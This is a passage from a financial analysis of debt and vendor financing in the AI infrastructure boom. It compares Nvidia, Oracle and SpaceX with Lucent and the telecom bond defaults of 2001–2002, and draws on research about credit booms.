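Critics call these arrangements circular financing. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Morgan Stanley's analysts had drawn a diagram of an "increasingly circular" group of AI companies. Lisa Shalett, an investment chief at the bank's wealth management business, warned that borrowing through private lenders made the risks harder to track.

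Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends $8 billion of it on chips that cost Nvidia $2 billion to make. Nvidia reports $8 billion of revenue and $6 billion of gross profit, and lists its stake as worth $10 billion. But it has spent $12 billion in cash and received only $8 billion. If the developer fails, Nvidia has lost $4 billion, and its reported revenue made independent demand for its chips look stronger than it was. If another customer would have paid $8 billion for the same chips without an investment, the failed deal leaves Nvidia $10 billion worse off than selling to that customer would have.

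If the developer succeeds, Nvidia gains both a customer and a valuable stake, so the arrangement is not a fraud and may not be a mistake. It becomes dangerous when many customers need the supplier's help to buy, because the supplier then can't judge real demand from its sales.

Lucent, once the largest American maker of telephone equipment, is the usual cautionary example. In the late 1990s it lent young telecom companies money to buy its products. By 2000 it had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its yearly revenue. One of those customers, Winstar, had a credit line of up to $2 billion and went bankrupt in April 2001. Lucent lost money on its loans while orders were falling, and revenue from its remaining businesses dropped by more than half in two years.

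Nvidia replied to the comparison in a November 2025 memo to analysts. It wrote that, unlike Lucent, it did not rely on vendor financing to increase its revenue. It also said that its customers took 53 days on average to pay, that its investments were small next to its sales, and that the companies it invested in earned most of their money from customers other than Nvidia.

The argument that customers pay Nvidia promptly remains fairly strong. In July 2026 they owed it $63.1 billion, about 60 days of sales. They were paying more slowly than in 2025, but still much sooner than they would repay a loan lasting several years. When Nvidia buys shares in a customer, the customer also gets cash without taking on fixed payments, so the investment doesn't make it more likely to default.

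Later events have weakened the other parts of the reply. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on stakes in the six months to July, equal to 24% of its revenue. Since then it has guaranteed OpenAI's rent and offered to support chip loans. The Ohio guarantee alone equals about 29% of Nvidia's revenue over the four quarters to October. Lucent's customer loans and guarantees in 2000 totaled a smaller share of its revenue.

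The most important difference between Nvidia and Lucent is Nvidia's profits. With a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia spends only a quarter of a product's price on making it, which limits its loss if a customer doesn't pay. Lucent never earned enough to absorb losses on this scale. Many of Nvidia's largest customers can also pay from their own cash, as Alphabet and Microsoft do. The comparison with Lucent fits Nvidia's dealings with OpenAI and smaller cloud companies much better than its business as a whole.

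Outside lenders are also supposed to provide most of the money in the new program. Nvidia would therefore lose less than if it lent all the money itself, but the remaining risk would fall on investors who may know less than Nvidia about the customers and the chips.

### Who holds the risk

The Fed's November report is the most detailed official account of who now bears these risks. Lichtenberg reports that junk bond funds, life insurers and various private lending funds hold the riskier parts of the debt that developers raise against cloud companies' leases. Some of these investors have also borrowed money themselves. Morgan Stanley arranged the Broadcom-backed financing of Anthropic's chips and also lent money to investors in it, so a loss on the chips could reach the bank through those investors.

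The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to this network. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the exposure is to large technology companies, data center developers, special financing companies, private lenders and utilities. The total is a poor measure of likely losses because it counts a loan to Microsoft the same as a loan to a half-built data center. The Fed also found that banks' capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, was near historic highs, while life insurers' leverage remained high.

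In a speech on November 16, Fed governor Michael Barr called the $3 trillion a "potential maximum nominal value". The Fed warned that the figure was not directly comparable with debt, since it adds up payments over many years at face value and includes guarantees that may never cost anything. Barr was more worried that investors might not know who would bear the losses, and so in a sell-off could avoid every borrower connected with AI, including sound ones.

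The Fed was partly concerned that these contracts could pass losses from weaker companies to strong ones. This supports ZeroHedge's view that reported debt understates the risk, but not its claim that one failure would bring down everyone else. Most guarantees cost the guarantor money only if a tenant or borrower fails, and even then the guarantor may have enough cash to pay.

In September and October the Fed surveyed 23 people at banks, funds and advisory firms, and 87% named AI as an important risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May. Their worries included high share prices and AI-driven cyberattacks as well as debt.

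The Bank of England had raised similar concerns in December 2025. It cited estimates that AI infrastructure would cost more than $5 trillion over five years and that about half the money would come from outside the companies, mostly as debt. It warned that closer ties between AI companies and lenders would make a fall in AI share prices more dangerous to the financial system. By the time of the Fed's report, advanced computing accounted for about 31% of the year's investment-grade bond sales by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023.

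## The telecom borrowing boom as a comparison

Duprey and Brewer both compare AI with the internet boom of the late 1990s. The closest parallel for lenders is telecom, where companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing borrowed to lay fiber-optic cable for internet traffic that did not yet exist. Traffic grew quickly, but the telecom bonds that defaulted in 2002 lost more than 80% of their face value on average.

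*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. It traces both to changes in technology and regulation, which made market forecasts very uncertain and, as it turned out, very inaccurate.

### The traffic forecast

The best-known forecast had internet traffic doubling every three or four months, or growing 700% to 1,500% a year. In *Internet growth*, Andrew Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T Labs, found that traffic on the main American networks had doubled only about once a year since 1997. It had grown at the faster rate only in 1995 and 1996.

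An error in the assumed growth rate compounds quickly. Suppose a company with a full network builds for three years on the assumption that traffic will double every four months, but traffic doubles only every year. Its capacity rises 512-fold while traffic rises eightfold, so it uses less than 2% of its network. Even if it then stops building, the network will take another six years to fill at the same rate of traffic growth, and the company must pay interest the whole time.

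Executives used the forecast to justify building more. When James Crowe, head of the fiber company Level 3, discussed its third-quarter 2000 results with analysts, he cited the doubling as proof that fiber supply could not meet demand within a few years.

The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days may have started as a description of supply. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) points to an April 1998 US Commerce Department paper that cited this estimate from UUNET, an internet carrier owned by WorldCom. Three days later, in *Re* (2010), he explained that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about their own network's capacity. One carrier's expansion had become a reason for the whole industry to expand. Investors could make the same mistake with AI if they treated Nvidia's chip sales as proof of how much people will pay to use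 AI.

Estimates of how much fiber was unused are rough. In his talk *Internet growth myths*, Odlyzko concluded that there was a glut that would take a long time to absorb. A column on the trade site ClickZ credits him with finding that capacity grew 125 times as much as demand between 1998 and 2001. If traffic doubled every year, capacity would have grown a thousandfold, so the figure probably counts what the fiber could have carried with the newest equipment, including strands that nobody had switched on.

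Odlyzko had exact measurements for one link, between the Swiss academic network and the United States. From May 1996 to February 2001, its traffic grew by 88% a year, or about twentyfold in total, and its capacity grew by 165% a year, or about a hundredfold. The share of capacity in use therefore fell by about four fifths. He considered some of the spare capacity useful because lightly used links respond faster, which users like. But a carrier can repay its lenders only if customers pay enough for the faster service.

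### What the lenders lost

Lenders worldwide held about $1 trillion of telecom debt after the crash, according to ClickZ, though that estimate may include older phone companies with steady profits. Many newer phone companies sold junk bonds. Moody's blamed the wave of defaults on slow economic growth, accounting scandals and the record amount of very risky junk bonds that companies had sold in the late 1990s, Investment Executive reports.

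*Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds* (Altman and Bana, 2003) reports that $96.9 billion of American and Canadian junk bonds defaulted in 2002, or 12.8% of the market. Telecom and other communications companies accounted for more than half of the total. About 40% of Europe's much smaller junk bond market defaulted that year, and well over 90% of those defaults were in telecom.

WorldCom was the largest failure, and its bonds had been rated investment grade. Its rating fell from A- to BBB and then, in May 2002, to junk. Two months later it defaulted on about $30 billion of bonds. The Global Treasurer's *Global Bond Default Rate Declined In July, Gradual Improvement Expected* (2002) reports a lower figure from Moody's, $23.2 billion, but Moody's listed the bonds of two WorldCom subsidiaries, Intermedia and MCI, separately.

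WorldCom's bonds traded at 12 to 14 cents on the dollar after the default. Even investors who had bought them at 40 cents a few months earlier, thinking them cheap, lost about two thirds of their money. WorldCom had reported fraudulent earnings, but Altman and Bana believe it went bankrupt because it lost credibility and could no longer refinance its debts. They also think its finances looked like a junk-rated company's long before the rating agencies downgraded it.

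Global Crossing, which built undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. Only $620 million of its defaulted bonds had been investment grade when issued, so most of its bondholders knew they were buying junk. Altman and Bana list it among companies that defaulted on bonds just one or two years old.

Communications bonds traded at an average of about 16 cents on the dollar just after default, though the final payout could be higher or lower. Altman and Bana show that recoveries tend to be lowest when defaults are most common, because many bondholders are trying to sell at once.

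The default rates calculated for Nvidia, Oracle and SpaceX are based on a recovery of 40 cents on the dollar, which would be too optimistic in a crash like this one. With a recovery of 16 cents, Nvidia's average spread in June would cover losses from a default rate of 0.5% a year instead of 0.7%, barely above the 0.42% in S&P's worst recorded year for investment-grade companies. SpaceX's June spreads would cover a rate of 1.3% to 2.1%, and the December price of Oracle's default swaps would cover 4.6% instead of 6.4%.

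Britain's railway boom of the 1840s also lost investors money but built a network, much of which served passengers for generations. A smaller boom in the 1830s had produced lines that eventually made money, which encouraged people to ignore the skeptics in the 1840s. The losses became clear only after the new lines opened and earned much less than their backers had promised. Shareholders had supplied most of the money, so they bore most of the losses.

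### How AI differs

AI's main borrowers are much more profitable than the telecom newcomers were. Anders Persson, head of fixed income at the asset manager Nuveen, analyzed technology companies' debt during the dot-com boom. He recalled that most issuers then had no free cash flow and some had no revenue (Gerut, 2026, *Google, Meta and the AI ‘hyperscalers’ are on a $1 trillion borrowing binge*). The five large cloud companies, here including Oracle, had more cash than debt at the end of 2025.

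This difference is the most reassuring one for lenders to Nvidia, Microsoft or Alphabet, but it is less reassuring for Oracle's lenders. Oracle's BBB- rating is lower than WorldCom's was a few months before WorldCom failed. Its roughly $127 billion of bonds are more than four times the amount WorldCom defaulted on, or more than twice after adjusting for inflation. Oracle's software business brings in real cash, and in November the company could still sell bonds, though at a high cost. But it also depends on being able to refinance its debt, an ability WorldCom lost.

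AI companies also make fuller use of what they have built than telecom companies did. Oracle's customers were using nearly all of its AI chips in the August quarter, while much of the new fiber in the telecom boom carried no traffic. This is good evidence against a glut in 2026 but weak evidence about 2028, because a current shortage doesn't show how much more to build. The Swiss link was badly congested in late 1998, so its managers tripled the capacity. Traffic growth sped up only briefly and then returned to its usual rate.

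Fiber lasts for decades, so a buyer could get it cheaply after a bankruptcy and wait for traffic to catch up. Chips lose value too quickly for that. If an AI glut took six years to clear, as in the fiber example, chips that lost 25% of their value each year would be worth 18% of their original price, and chips that lost 40% a year would be worth 5%. Lenders who rely on chips as security are therefore worse off than lenders who relied on fiber, unless the borrower repays quickly, as SpaceX must under its chip lease. Buildings and power connections last longer, as fiber does.

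The difference between fiber and chips is smaller than their physical lifetimes suggest, though. Odlyzko noted that carriers sold capacity on undersea cables in 25-year contracts, yet a customer whose traffic doubled every year would need eight times as much capacity after three years. He thought companies should treat such a contract as lasting about three years. Surplus chips also go out of date quickly, so a glut of them should end sooner than a glut of fiber.

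AI's reliance on a few customers is not reassuring. Oracle and SpaceX are counting on a handful of companies to rent their chips, whereas a fiber network could carry almost anyone's traffic. Oracle has signed contracts, while Crowe was relying on a forecast, but those contracts protect Oracle's lenders only if OpenAI can pay.

### Research on credit booms

*Issuer Quality and Corporate Bond Returns* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2013) tests whether lending to riskier borrowers predicts poor returns for lenders. For each year from 1962 to 2008, Greenwood and Hanson estimated listed companies' default risk from their debts, share prices and volatility, and ranked the companies in ten groups, with the riskiest in the highest group. Their first measure is the average rank of the companies whose debt had grown most minus that of the companies whose debt had grown least. A high number means that riskier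 companies were doing more of the borrowing. Their second measure, which goes back to 1926, is the share of nonfinancial companies' new bonds that were rated junk.

When the first measure worsened by one standard deviation, a typical-sized swing, junk bonds' return relative to Treasuries was about 4.5 percentage points lower over the next year. The measure explained 12% of the variation in those returns over one year and 29% over three, and it predicted them better than the total amount of borrowing did. The effect was a little over half as large for BBB bonds and about a quarter as large for AAA bonds. The result therefore matters less for most AI borrowers than for junk issuers.

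The table sets both measures beside Altman and Bana's figures for junk bonds.

| Year | Junk share of new bonds | Risk gap between heavy and light borrowers | Junk default rate | Price after default (cents on the dollar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 42% | 0.40 | 1.23% | 52 |
| 1997 | 50% | 0.62 | 1.25% | 54 |
| 1998 | 41% | 0.98 | 1.60% | 36 |
| 1999 | 31% | 0.37 | 4.15% | 28 |
| 2000 | 18% | 0.18 | 5.07% | 26 |
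| 2001 | 20% | −0.41 | 9.80% | 26 |
| 2002 | 25% | −0.81 | 12.79% | 25 |

The risk gap gave an early warning. In 1998 it was the widest since 1969, even though hardly any junk bonds were defaulting. By 2000 it was slightly below its long-run average of 0.25, and in 2001 it suggested that the heaviest borrowers were unusually safe. Yet in 2002 junk bonds returned 16 percentage points less than ten-year Treasuries. The measures describe new borrowing, so they can improve while investors still hold bad loans from earlier years.

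One explanation Greenwood and Hanson consider for the low returns is that lenders who have seen few defaults for several years expect this to continue, which resembles Minsky's account of prosperity. Another is that low interest rates lead some institutions to buy riskier bonds for the extra yield. The data fit both explanations to some degree, and Greenwood and Hanson don't choose between them or claim that poor borrowers cause the low returns.

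In a 2015 paper on leveraged bubbles, the economists Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied share and house prices in 17 countries over about 140 years. They counted a bubble when inflation-adjusted prices rose unusually far above trend and then fell by more than 15% within three years. Bubbles that coincided with a credit boom led to deeper recessions and slower recoveries than other bubbles, and credit-fueled housing bubbles were especially harmful.

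The American recession of 2001 was short, which fits their findings if the internet boom counts as mainly a share bubble. But they measured credit by bank lending, and much of the money for telecom and AI came from bond investors. By their measure, the AI boom could appear to involve little credit, even though the companies have borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars. Losses on bonds would probably do less harm than losses at banks, which may respond by cutting off other borrowers. But the large banks are also exposed to AI borrowers, which makes this less comforting.

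### Nvidia, Oracle and SpaceX in order

The credit quality of borrowers fell within June but did not decline steadily over the year, although Sparks's headline, which names Nvidia, Oracle "and Now SpaceX", suggests that lenders moved from the strongest borrower to the weakest. Oracle sold its $25 billion of bonds in February, when S&P rated it BBB. Nvidia, rated AA, followed on June 15, and SpaceX, rated BBB, eight days later. Oracle returned in November with a rating of BBB-, a few days after Microsoft had sold bonds with the highest possible rating.

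Borrowing also became more expensive, whereas in an overheated market it tends to get cheaper as borrowers weaken. In Greenwood and Hanson's data, a one-standard-deviation drop in borrower quality went with credit about 0.6 percentage points a year cheaper for BBB companies and 1.7 points cheaper for junk-rated ones. Lenders charged Oracle and SpaceX much more in November than they had in February and June. Of the three companies' sales, Oracle's in February looked most like a sign of overheating, because huge demand let a weakening borrower pay less than its banks would have considered fair.

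Three companies are far too few for a real test, and this comparison includes them because Sparks chose to write about them. Greenwood and Hanson compared heavy and light borrowers across the whole market, year by year, and did not look at the order in which companies sold bonds. They also measured how much each company's debt grew, so SpaceX's June sale would have counted for little, because most of it replaced an existing loan. Debt that a separate entity owes, such as the bonds for Meta's Hyperion campus, might not show up at all.

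Their simpler measure, the junk share of new bonds, could give false comfort in 2026. When Microsoft and Alphabet sell tens of billions of dollars of highly rated bonds, that share falls, even if data center developers sell more junk, as they did in early 2026. To apply the test properly, an investor would have to look at these smaller borrowers separately and check whether lenders were charging them enough for the risk.
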